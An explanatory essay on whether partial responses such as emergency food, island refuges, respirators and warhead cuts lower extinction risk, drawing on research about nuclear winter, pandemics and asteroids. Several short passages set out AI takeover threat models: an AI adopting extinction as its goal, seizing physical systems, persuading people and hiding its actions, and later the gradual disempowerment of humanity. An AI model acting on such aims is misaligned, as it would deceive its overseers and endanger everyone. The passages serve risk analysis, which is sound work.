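# Can Partial Responses Reduce Existential Risk?

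## The claim and what extinction would require

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers study threats such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, and ways to make the worst outcomes less likely. Most of the measures they discuss are partial. An asteroid survey does nothing about viruses, and a treaty that halves the number of nuclear warheads leaves the other half in place. Such measures may seem to matter little to the survival of the species, because so much of the danger remains.

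The contrary claim is that a response can leave most of a disaster's harms untouched and still lower the chance that the disaster ends the human species. As an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause extinction, a disaster must kill everyone or prevent a lasting recovery.
2. Many of a disaster's harms, however terrible, are not needed for either result.
3. So a response that blocks a needed step lowers the probability of extinction, even if it leaves the other harms as they were.

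Three Oxford researchers, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, state the first premise in nearly those words in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They point out that people live all over the planet, that some go for months without outside contact, and that some have several years' food in store. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

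Luisa Rodriguez reached a similar view in her research post *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* She puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, and her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Part of her confidence comes from a calculation. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all the groups die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same chance of dying out, that figure rises to 45 per cent, though Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be so likely to die out.

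Her figures assume that each group's fate is independent of the others', and she warns that they are too low if their fates are linked. The assumption fits a local drought but not a worldwide failure of harvests. She considers only whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. Her post is therefore decent evidence that killing everyone is hard, but much weaker evidence about whether the survivors' descendants would recover permanently.

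The second premise depends on what "needed" means. A large asteroid would destroy everything near the point of impact, but people on the other side of the world would survive the blast. If they died, it would probably be because dust in the atmosphere had stopped crops from growing for years. A response that got them through the famine could save the species even if it protected nothing in the impact zone.

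Vermeer's Scientific American article lists the steps needed for a different threat, the extermination of humanity by an AI system. His team identified four requirements. The system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep going without human support once society had begun to collapse. The team judged that a system lacking any one of these would fail to cause extinction. It might still kill a great many people with the other three.

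Harms that are not necessary for extinction can still make it more likely. No route to extinction strictly requires a regional war, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that one could hinder the international cooperation on which many defences depend.

A step is "needed" only for a particular route to extinction. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper on existential risk in law and policy, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue that a single catastrophe may be sufficient to end humanity without being necessary, since slower and less direct routes can also end it. Obstacles on one route may then have little or no effect on whether humanity survives. Liu and colleagues add that an easy fix can tempt policymakers to stop there. The three-step argument shows that a reduction in risk is possible, but not how large it is. Its size depends on how reliably the response blocks the step, how often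 the step would have decided the outcome, and how much danger arises from other routes.

### Three senses of "partial"

A source of damage is anything that can cause harm in a threat: a separate hazard, an actor, or one of the ways a single disaster kills. A partial response leaves some sources of damage unaddressed, or weakens them without removing them. The word covers three different situations:

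- Some harms of one threat remain: emergency food for the years after an asteroid impact does nothing about the blast.
- Some threats remain: a spacecraft that deflects asteroids does nothing about pandemics.
- A threat is weaker but still present: halving a world stockpile of some 12,000 nuclear warheads leaves about 6,000.

A response can be partial in its coverage, which is the share of the sources of risk it acts on, or in its strength, which is how much it reduces those sources. The emergency food and the spacecraft are partial in coverage, and the cut in warheads is partial in strength.

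The three-step argument fits emergency food best, because that response acts on the step that extinction would require. Asteroid deflection could work perfectly and still leave nearly all of humanity's background risk, which is the existential risk from all the threats that a given response does not address. With warhead cuts, the difficulty is the residual risk, which is what remains after a response has taken effect, since halving the number of warheads need not halve the chance of extinction. Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons to lower extinction risk, but in the same Scientific American article he reports his team's judgement that even the entire stockpile would most likely not cause extinction. If that judgement is right, cuts can affect extinction risk mainly indirectly, for instance by leaving the world better able to cope with a later disaster. They could matter a good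 deal more if the judgement is wrong.

### Extinction and other existential catastrophes

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster severe enough to threaten civilisation, whether or not it leads to extinction. It is harder to distinguish extinction from the wider class of existential catastrophes.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, begins by arguing that even extinction needs a more careful definition. Humanity will eventually die out, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction. It also would not be a disaster in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species or gave way to successors with comparable intelligence and capacity for well-being. She therefore suggests that the best definition confined to extinction is the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

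She then gives three cases that definition misses but analysts fear about as much. A nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. An oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction come sooner. In each case, people survive but lose most of what the future could have held.

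A partial response can prevent extinction without preventing other existential catastrophes. Emergency food, for example, might keep a few hundred thousand people alive whose descendants never rebuild civilization. Greaves explores broader definitions under which any event about as bad as premature extinction counts as an existential catastrophe. Under such a definition, the food would have prevented extinction, but an existential catastrophe may still have occurred. Someone who reports that a measure "reduces existential risk" should therefore say whether it makes extinction or these other catastrophes less likely.

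### The three defence layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the process leading to extinction in the narrow sense into three phases. They match each phase with a defence layer, a stage at which people can stop the process.

Prevention reduces the likelihood that a catastrophe happens. Response reduces the likelihood that a catastrophe becomes global, and resilience reduces the likelihood that a global catastrophe causes extinction. In emergency management, "response" usually means help during and just after a disaster, but Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also include preparations made beforehand to limit the damage. The boundaries between the layers are loose, and one activity may help at several of them.

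A disaster has to get through all three layers of defence to cause human extinction, so the probability of extinction is calculated by multiplying the chances of it getting through each one. Stopping it at any one layer is enough to prevent extinction. Resilience measures are the most extreme kind of partial response. They take effect after a global catastrophe has already happened, when billions of people may be dead, so they prevent almost none of that suffering but can still prevent extinction.

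How much the response layer can do depends on how the disaster grows. The framework calls a disaster a large risk if it does worldwide damage before anyone can react. A leverage risk reaches global scale in a few big jumps, as when a few people in a chain of command launch a nuclear war. A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does, so it usually gives people more chances to intervene.

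### How a global catastrophe could finish off the survivors

The last phase matters most to the claim about partial responses because it separates disasters that humanity survives from those that cause extinction. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors distinguish five classes of risk at this stage.

| Class | How it would end the species | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | The harm is everywhere that people are or could plausibly be | A deadly gamma-ray burst strikes the whole planet |
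| Vector | People carry the harm with them wherever they go | A very lethal virus spreads widely before symptoms appear |
| Agency | A deliberate actor tries to reach everybody | An AI agent kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives |
| Habitat | The environment can no longer support human life | Dust from an asteroid impact stops agriculture for many years |
| Capability | Society permanently loses an ability that it needs in order to last | Civilisation collapses, never recovers, and a later disaster wipes out the remnant |

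Ubiquity, vector and agency risks kill everyone directly, which corresponds to the first half of the opening premise. Habitat and capability risks correspond to the second half, in which some people survive the catastrophe but their line later dies out. The division is not perfectly sharp. A disaster that killed 99.9999 per cent of people would leave roughly 8,000 survivors, so to cause extinction it would still have to stop them from recovering. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that such a disaster must have had some way of reaching practically everyone, so the analysis of direct risks applies to it as well.

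Each class of risk requires a different step to cause extinction. A vector has to reach people who have little contact with anyone else, such as submarine crews and isolated peoples. An agent has to reach them too, but unlike a virus, it can anticipate their survival plans and act against them. So a hiding place that would protect people from a pandemic might not protect them from a determined enemy. Ubiquity risks leave almost no room for a response at this stage, and the only remedy proposed, human settlements on other planets, is a distant one.

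Capability risks are the hardest to judge because they might take hundreds or thousands of years to end in extinction, and nobody knows how likely a collapsed civilisation is to stay collapsed. If permanent collapse is likely, measures that help survivors rebuild become especially important. If survivors would nearly always recover, even after enormous destruction, effort is better spent on disasters that can get past the resilience layer in some other way.

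### Where people could stop a pandemic and an asteroid

Suppose that terrorists release an engineered virus. In the framework of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, this is a malicious risk in its origin, a cascading risk as it spreads, and a vector risk in its last phase. All three layers of defence offer a real chance of stopping it. At the prevention stage, governments can combat extremism and restrict access to dangerous information. Once the virus is out, early detection matters a great deal because an epidemic grows exponentially, so a response in the first weeks may achieve far more than the same response later. A long incubation period is dangerous because it lets the virus spread before anyone knows to look for it. If containment fails, humanity can still survive in communities the virus never reaches.

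Vermeer's team reached a compatible conclusion by different reasoning. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100 per cent lethality, and they rated pandemics a plausible extinction threat. According to the Scientific American article, the main obstacle to extinction is that communities would isolate themselves, and an attacker would have to infect or otherwise kill those as well. On this account, even a vast number of deaths in cities would not be enough to cause extinction.

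An asteroid large enough to cause an impact winter offers fewer chances to intervene. It is a natural risk by origin, and astronomers may be able to find it and engineers to deflect it. After it hits, there is hardly any time to keep the damage from becoming global, so money for a response at that stage would largely be wasted. That leaves resilience. For this purpose the asteroid is a habitat risk, and isolation alone does not help people whose crops have failed along with everyone else's. They need food that does not depend on a normal growing season, or stores large enough to last until the sky clears.

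The same partial measure can therefore be decisive against one threat and nearly useless against another. Isolation might protect a remote island from the virus, but without food reserves its people might starve after the impact. Ample food stores might get a crowded city through the winter without protecting it from the virus.

On the opposing view, only near-complete protection works against some threats, because one unguarded laboratory or uncontrolled system is enough to cause disaster. A well-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world", in which a new technology makes devastation almost certain unless society can prevent nearly every misuse. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies to Vermeer's team on the forum LessWrong. In the discussion under it, one participant argues that once an AI system controls humanity, having scattered survivors offers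 no lasting protection against extinction, since the system would have billions of years to kill them.

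## Finding the harms that decide survival

Judging a partial response starts with listing the ways the disaster would kill people. The next step is to determine whether each one could reach the last survivors, and whether it would last longer than they could hold out. Ranking the harms this way often gives a different order than ranking them by number of deaths.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply much the same method to a single threat. They describe an AI catastrophe as a chain in which a harmful effect occurs and spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and then recovery fails. Each link needs its own evidence. For example, proof that an AI system could bring down the world's banks would support an early link but would not show that anyone would die.

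### The harms of a nuclear war

Nuclear war suits this exercise because researchers have studied several of its harms separately. Their usual worst case is a full-scale war between Russia and the United States, in which 4,400 warheads explode over cities and the fires lift 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuclear winter that would follow. By the end of the second year, the world's croplands would on average be 16°C colder and get 85 per cent less sunlight and 68 per cent less rain. The winter could last 10 to 15 years.

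| Harm | Could it reach the last survivors? | What emergency food does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Blast and fire | No: they destroy the targets and their surroundings | Nothing |
| Fallout | Probably not: it is worst downwind of the explosions and fades with time | Very little |
| Famine from lost sunlight | Possibly: harvests fail in both hemispheres for years | Acts on it directly |
| Collapse of trade and industry | Mainly by making the famine worse | Replaces some imports, but itself needs fuel, parts and transport |
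| Further conflict | Possibly, if fighting destroys the remaining food or an enemy pursues survivors | Helps indirectly, by making food less scarce |

The blasts would hit the warring states and probably their allies. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, ranks the nine nuclear-armed states as most at risk, followed by NATO members and countries under American protection such as Japan and Australia. Remote islands are unlikely targets. Fallout is harder to judge, and the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that Congress requested, left it out.

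Famine has the widest reach of the five harms, and the loss of trade and industry would deepen it by cutting off fertiliser, fuel and spare parts. Some of the damage would be unrelated to food, and a food programme would not repair it. According to a study that Jehn and colleagues cite, frost would penetrate the ground deeply enough that it could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25 degrees latitude. Conflict among the survivors is the least researched of the five harms.

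A food response therefore addresses one harm in the table fully, two partly and the others hardly at all. Its coverage is low but includes the harm that comes closest to reaching everyone.

### How many people emergency food could feed

The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce have worked for years on how to feed people if crops fail worldwide. Much of the research now comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit to which Denkenberger belongs. *Resilient Foods for Preventing Global Famine* (García Martínez, Behr et al., 2025), a review that Denkenberger and Pearce co-wrote, surveys "resilient foods", which people could still produce in a much colder and darker climate. They include cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, sugar made from wood fibre in converted paper mills, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas.

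Rivers and colleagues estimated how much such foods would help. They combined published forecasts of crop, fish and pasture losses under 150 million tonnes of soot with data on the food system in 2020. They then used an optimisation program to find the best use of the available food, month by month over ten years. They ran it separately for each country to model a world without food trade, and once for the whole globe to model a world with trade. They report the share of people who could receive 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month, assuming everyone else receives nothing.

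| Measures in place | Share fed without food trade | Share fed with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste; feed and biofuel crops go to people after some months | 29% | 52% |
| The same, plus rationing and people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| The same, plus resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

The cheapest changes help a great deal. Without trade, using ordinary food more carefully raises the share from 15 to 51 per cent, and the new foods add another 17 points. With trade, the new foods add 40 points, enough to feed everyone with a little to spare. Timing also matters. In the model, Nigeria enters the crisis with small stores and a late growing season, so without trade many people there starve in the first six months, before the new foods arrive.

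Rivers and colleagues treat these percentages as upper limits on how many people would survive the famine, because they assume that governments have spent $30 million to $300 million on preparations before the resilient foods are needed and that banks and currencies still work. They also leave out deaths from the blasts, damaged infrastructure, continuing war, food riots, migration, hoarding and economic collapse.

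Even so, the worst figure in the table, 15 per cent, is 1.2 billion of the world's eight billion people. The harms that the model leaves out would have to kill all but one in every 15,000 of them to reach 80,000, the top of Rodriguez's danger range for extinction.

Stored food is another reason to doubt that famine alone would kill everyone. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), an overview for a United Nations panel, cites an estimate that the world holds about three-quarters of a year's food. That would feed eight billion people for nine months or, in principle, 600 million people for ten years, even if nobody grew anything in that time. In practice, much of it would spoil, burn or sit in the wrong country. But almost all of it would have to be lost or out of reach for everyone to starve.

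Emergency food could thus save more than a billion lives in a nuclear winter but reduce the direct risk of extinction only slightly, because many people would probably survive the famine without it. Its indirect effect on survival may be larger, because well-fed societies have less reason to fight over what remains and a better chance of keeping the institutions and skills they would need in a later disaster. Emergency food would have a larger direct effect in a darker or longer winter than the one in the model, such as one caused by a very large asteroid.

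### Newer evidence on crops and trade

Since 2025, researchers have begun to test the assumptions behind these estimates. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) simulated six major crops under 16, 47 and 150 million tonnes of soot. If farmers kept their present planting patterns, the calories harvested in the worst year would fall by 23, 53 and 85 per cent respectively. In the most severe case, moving crops to more suitable places and planting more cold-tolerant ones such as rapeseed could roughly double output, from 15 to about 30 per cent of normal. That would save a vast number of people but still leave a widespread famine.

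Another model gives a similar loss for maize. In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, Shi and colleagues (2025) estimate that production would fall by 7 per cent after a small regional war and by 80 per cent after a global one, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. They also estimate that damage from ultraviolet light would peak six to eight years after the war and could cut maize production by a further 7 per cent. A two-year food store would run out years before production recovered.

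All these models have to predict how plants would grow in conditions that no farmer has seen. The first direct test came in May 2026. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers that reproduced the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. In tropical conditions, all three crops produced usable yields, with wheat at about 60 per cent of today's global average. In temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The team could still gather grain by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less. Current crop models omit this kind of failure, so they may overestimate temperate harvests. The tropical wheat figure comes from only six pots, and the canola and potato figures from one pot each.

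The main estimates also leave out the loss of industry. In *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) calculate that farmers without fertiliser or tractors could feed over half the world's population by the fourth year, using draught animals to work old and new fields. That is encouraging for survival because it needs so little technology. But people would first have to live on stored food for three years without slaughtering their draught animals for food.

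Trade is the weakest assumption in the hopeful scenarios. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan that produces 37 million tonnes of soot. They assumed that each country's exports would fall by the same percentage as its harvest. Most countries would lose 50 to 100 per cent of their imports of the staple crops, mainly because the cold would cut the big exporters' harvests so much. The true loss could be greater, since a country short of food might stop exporting entirely, or smaller, since the model does not let countries find new suppliers.

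In his overview for the UN panel, Jehn concludes that nothing in physics or current technology prevents humanity from growing enough food in a nuclear winter. The obstacles are distribution, trade and coordination, and he knows of no clear plan for keeping trade going after a nuclear war. He points to the rice crisis of 2007–2008, when countries imposed comparable export bans after a far smaller shock.

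Researchers disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. A nuclear war would cause one only if burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere, and nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn. According to Jehn, published estimates range from nuclear winter being impossible to it being guaranteed. The National Academies also found that the fires and their emissions were among the most uncertain factors. If the low estimates are right, a nuclear war would cause much less famine, so emergency food would do less good.

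### Which known threats could kill everyone?

In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) review what researchers know about each of the main extinction threats. They judge that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats.

Natural threats look fairly weak on this test. One team calculated from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the chance of extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 per year. That record covers people who did not depend on electricity or global supply chains, so it may be a poor guide to how modern societies would cope. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could wipe out humanity. An asteroid about ten kilometres across, as large as the one that struck 66 million years ago, is a more serious threat, but some researchers expect groups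 of people to survive even that.

Estimates differ most for disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report no credible account of how a natural pandemic could cause extinction by itself. It would have to reach almost everyone and kill, or sterilise, almost everyone it reached. In one of the worst precedents, European diseases killed, by one estimate, 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. For engineered pathogens, Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the probability of full extinction "extremely low" but do not rule it out. The philosopher Toby Ord puts his estimate for the coming century as high as 1 in 30.

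Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct extinction risk from climate change very low, while Kemp and colleagues object that researchers have barely explored the worst cases. Opinions on advanced AI are sharply divided. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or an equally bad outcome. This result is hard to use here because it doesn't separate extinction from other outcomes considered equally bad.

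For most of these threats, the evidence that one disaster could kill everyone is weak. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think extinction may be more plausible when several threats combine, as when a pandemic strikes a population that is already starving. Responders should therefore also look for harms that would not kill the last survivors directly but could remove the food, medicine or cooperation that would have protected them from the next disaster.

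### Islands as refuges

An island can protect its inhabitants without helping the billions of people elsewhere. Covid-19 gave some evidence of how well islands do this. According to figures Jehn and colleagues collected, islands suffered 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 194.3 elsewhere, although their health systems were generally less well prepared. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, many of them islands, had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected in 2020–2021, while places that did not try had 166.5 more. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere.

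These comparisons do not prove that the closures caused all of the difference, since the successful places also tended to have stable governments and public trust. The bigger difficulty is applying them to extinction. Cutting deaths by two-thirds is an excellent result against Covid-19, but it means the virus still got in. If a disease killed nearly everyone it infected, a single undetected arrival could undo the whole effort. Some islands kept Covid-19 out for long periods, and this is the relevant evidence, since it at least shows that a modern state can keep a virus out when the danger is visible.

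Surviving a loss of sunlight requires different strengths. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared islands in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2023). Jehn and colleagues report that Boyd and Wilson thought Australia, New Zealand and Iceland had the best prospects, partly because all three could grow enough food for their own populations. The surrounding ocean also keeps islands from cooling as much as the middle of a continent would. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow far more food than they need but lack the industry to keep a modern society going without trade.

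That last weakness matters less for extinction than for national planning. Boyd and Wilson were looking for places that could sustain an industrial society. A few hundred thousand farmers and fishers on Pacific islands could keep the species alive without meeting that standard. Whether their descendants could rebuild what the rest of the world had lost is a separate question, and New Zealand's factories and universities would improve the chances of recovery.

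### Protective equipment for essential workers

Some measures protect a small group because many people depend on it. In an engineered pandemic, the obvious group is the workers who supply food, water and electricity and maintain public order. If they fall ill or stay home out of fear, uninfected people may die of thirst or hunger.

Gopal and colleagues, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins summarise, describe two kinds of pandemic that could bring down civilisation. In a "wildfire" pandemic, one or more diseases spread openly and cause food, water and power supplies to break down. In a "stealth" pandemic, an infection with no early symptoms spreads to most of humanity before anyone knows it is dangerous.

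Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of Gopal's co-authors, had already proposed a defence against the open kind in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He wants governments to stockpile protective equipment good enough to keep essential workers on the job during the worst outbreak. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a biosecurity researcher and grant-maker, made reusable respirators a central part of his 2025 proposals, along with measures to clean indoor air. Respirators filter out airborne particles whatever the pathogen is, so governments can buy them before anyone knows which disease is coming, whereas scientists usually have to identify the threat before they can develop a vaccine.

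Suppose one person in six works in an essential job and receives this equipment, so coverage is about 17 per cent. The other five get no direct protection from the virus, but they can stay at home because food still reaches the shops and water still comes out of the tap. This benefit depends on the workers having equipment that fits, training to use it, and enough confidence in it to turn up.

The same stockpile of respirators could sit unopened while a stealth pandemic spread, because people would not know to use it without early detection. Respirators would also do little for people who don't rely on essential workers, such as an isolated forest community, and those people might well be the last survivors if the disease spread everywhere else. Like emergency food, respirators probably do more to preserve a functioning civilisation than to save the last few thousand humans.

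### Would small refuges matter more?

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson argues for protecting the last few people directly. He starts from the sizes of past disasters. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event kills more than *x* people is roughly proportional to *x*^(−α), a pattern known as a power law. When α is below 1, a disaster ten times as deadly is less than ten times as rare, so the biggest events account for most of the expected deaths. Hanson argues that wars and earthquakes follow this pattern, although nobody has observed whether it holds for events large enough to threaten the species.

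Whether anyone survives a disaster of that size depends on how much people's vulnerability varies. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, an event that kills almost everyone needs only slightly more force to kill the rest, so prevention is the only hope. If a few people are much better protected, which is what a refuge is meant to achieve, the event has to be far stronger to kill them too.

In a pandemic that would otherwise kill three billion people, better hospitals might save 100 million, a million times as many as a sealed refuge for 100 people could. But the hospitals would fail completely against a virus that killed everyone within reach, and the refuge could then decide whether any humans survived. Someone who wants to reduce deaths should therefore pay for the hospitals, while someone whose only aim is to prevent extinction has a reason to pay for the refuge if such a virus is likely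 enough.

A hundred survivors could not run an industrial economy, so they would have to begin again by hunting, gathering and simple farming. Hanson therefore suggested including among them people who already live that way. One hundred is also the bottom of Rodriguez's range for a viable population, which leaves no room for accidents.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, doubted in 2015 that new refuges would add much. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, his reason was that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. A new refuge changes the outcome only if the disaster kills all of those groups and spares the refuge. Many disasters would be too mild for the refuge to be needed, and others would kill its occupants too, so the range in which it helps may be narrow.

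How narrow it is depends on the threat. A submarine crew might escape a pandemic that ended within a few months, but it would not have food for a nuclear winter of ten years or more. Isolated peoples may avoid infection for a long time, but a change in climate could destroy the plants and animals they live on. The existing groups are therefore a better substitute for a refuge against a short pandemic than against a long famine. However, the food figures above suggest that many people would survive such a famine outside any refuge, which supports Beckstead's doubts for a different reason.

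A slow, hidden and extremely lethal disease is probably the best reason to build a new refuge. An empty bunker would give little protection, because people would enter only after the alarm, when some of them might already be infected. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed self-sufficient underground refuges that are always occupied, an idea Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite with approval. People who had been inside since before the first infection would be safe, as long as supplies and new residents did not bring the disease in.

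So Hanson can be right that a tiny refuge would be extremely valuable in the disaster it suits, even if Beckstead is right that this disaster may seldom occur. The choice then depends largely on how likely one thinks a disease is to reach every unprotected group. Published estimates for engineered pandemics range from "extremely low" to 1 in 30, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

### No place is safe from everything

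Jehn and colleagues reviewed the literature to see whether any region would do well in every kind of global catastrophe. Their database search returned 3,200 documents. They kept 75 after screening and added 77 that experts recommended. They looked at losses of sunlight, failures of electricity and industry, and biological disasters, and found no place resilient to every catastrophe.

Australia came closest. It is remote, grows a lot of food, has several climate zones and can close its borders. But its alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war, and it imports much of its medicine, fuel and fertiliser. New Zealand shares many of these advantages but has active volcanoes, a small industrial base and long coasts exposed to tsunamis. Iceland is well placed to isolate itself from a disease, but it is so far north that a nuclear winter would cool it severely.

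Some of the conflicts are hard to avoid by choosing a better site. Isolation that keeps out infected travellers also keeps out help after the power grid collapses. A large industrial base can switch to making emergency food when sunlight fails, but it usually depends on digital systems and long supply chains that a cyberattack could disrupt. Farms that use little fertiliser would lose less when factories stop, but they also produce less in normal years, which leaves less to store.

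The ranking deserves some caution because it reflects how often the literature named a country as resilient, or how often Jehn and colleagues could infer resilience from the country's characteristics. They listed a factor even if it was mentioned only once. Australia and New Zealand may appear so often partly because a small group of researchers has concentrated on them, and Boyd himself is a co-author of the review. The team presents its countries as illustrations and says a proper ranking would need measured indicators.

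The review also sets a higher standard than avoiding extinction, because it asks where a society could maintain its essential functions and people's welfare. A place can fall short of that standard while some of its inhabitants survive. The species could survive if different places failed in different disasters. A remote island could hold out against a pandemic, a high valley near the equator against an asteroid's tsunami and winter, and a region of small farms against the loss of industry. Several refuges with different weaknesses might together cover all three disasters, which no single refuge can do. Some threats could still overwhelm every refuge. In 2024 a group of biologists warned against creating "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of all known life. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the group feared these bacteria could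 evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If they spread through soil and water, closing a border to travellers might not keep them out.

### What can still go wrong for the survivors

Humanity can survive a disaster and still go extinct later if civilisation doesn't recover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues contrast two nuclear wars. In the first, a false alarm leads to a nuclear winter that kills everybody. In the second, a conventional war escalates and some people survive, but civilisation never recovers, and much later a catastrophe that an advanced society could easily have avoided wipes out humanity. Emergency food directly addresses the threat in the first war. In the second, the survivors might have had enough food from the start but lacked the knowledge, tools or institutions to rebuild.

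This is a reason to store more than food. Seeds, hand tools, basic medical supplies and printed instructions could help survivors rebuild, and so could a refuge population with a wide range of practical skills. How much these would help is unknown, because no modern society has had to recover from a collapse of that extent without outside help.

A deliberate enemy can anticipate where people will hide, so secrecy and the ability to move may be more useful than a large store of grain. Stopping the enemy before it gains lasting control of the planet may matter even more.

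Some existential catastrophes do not require anyone to die. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future of civilisation. This could happen gradually, as institutions hand over decisions to AI systems, and the population might remain large and prosperous throughout. Respirators and refuges would not help. The permanent dictatorship in Greaves's example might even take over the food stores and use them to keep its subjects obedient.

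## Calculating how far one response lowers the total risk

A measure can act on the right step and still change little, because that step seldom decides the outcome or because other threats are much larger. To work out its effect, we need to calculate how much it lowers the risk from the threat it addresses, and then how much that lowers the total risk from all threats. The two results can differ by a factor of thousands.

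### One threat

For a single threat, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues turn their three defence layers into a formula. The probability of extinction over a chosen period, such as the years until 2100, is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction.

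Take a threat with c at 20 per cent, g at 50 per cent and e at 10 per cent. Multiplying them gives a probability of extinction, p, of 1 per cent. Halving any one of the three lowers p to 0.5 per cent. A programme that makes the catastrophe half as likely therefore reduces the risk of extinction by as much as one that makes survivors half as likely to die out. The first would also spare far more people, which p does not measure.

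The same cut in percentage points lowers p by different amounts depending on the factor. Taking ten points off c lowers p from 1 to 0.5 per cent, taking ten off g lowers it to 0.8 per cent, and taking ten off e lowers it to zero. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore recommend asking how many times a given sum could halve each factor. If the sum could halve c once or e three times, spending it on e would leave an eighth of the risk instead of half.

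Several weak measures can also reduce risk as much as one strong measure. If three measures each reduce a different factor by 30 per cent and do not interfere with one another, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 of the original risk remains, or about 34 per cent.

A factor close to 100 per cent may be a poor one to try to reduce. To halve a chance of 98 per cent, a defence that now fails almost every time would have to work about half the time. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100 per cent, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on the other two layers.

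But a factor near 100 per cent shows only how badly a defence works today. The factor may be high because nothing can be done, as with the asteroid, or because nobody has tried. Suppose that, with today's defences, a hidden and extremely lethal disease would almost certainly kill everyone. A single refuge, occupied before the first infection and with an even chance of lasting, would halve e.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also expect the cheapest improvements in any layer to run out. A large budget should therefore go to all three layers, while a small one may do the most good in a single layer. Their formula doesn't show how to divide money between different threats. They also leave out interactions between the layers, although they mention that traffic restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment.

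### Several threats

Humanity gets through a century only if it survives every threat in it. If the threats are independent, which real ones often are not, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each:

survival = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

where each r is the risk of extinction from one threat.

If a world faces only two threats, one with a risk of 90 per cent and the other with a risk of 10 per cent, the chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, so the total risk is 91 per cent. Removing the smaller threat lowers the total risk to 90 per cent, while removing the larger one lowers it to 10 per cent.

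Removing the smaller threat helps only if humanity survives the larger one, which happens one time in ten, so it adds a tenth of 10 percentage points, or 1 point, to the chance of survival. Removing the larger threat adds nine-tenths of 90 points, or 81. The larger risk is nine times the smaller, but removing it adds 81 times as much. Toby Ord discusses this in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020), and the Princeton philosopher Adam Elga credits him with observing that the value of reducing one risk depends on the size of the others.

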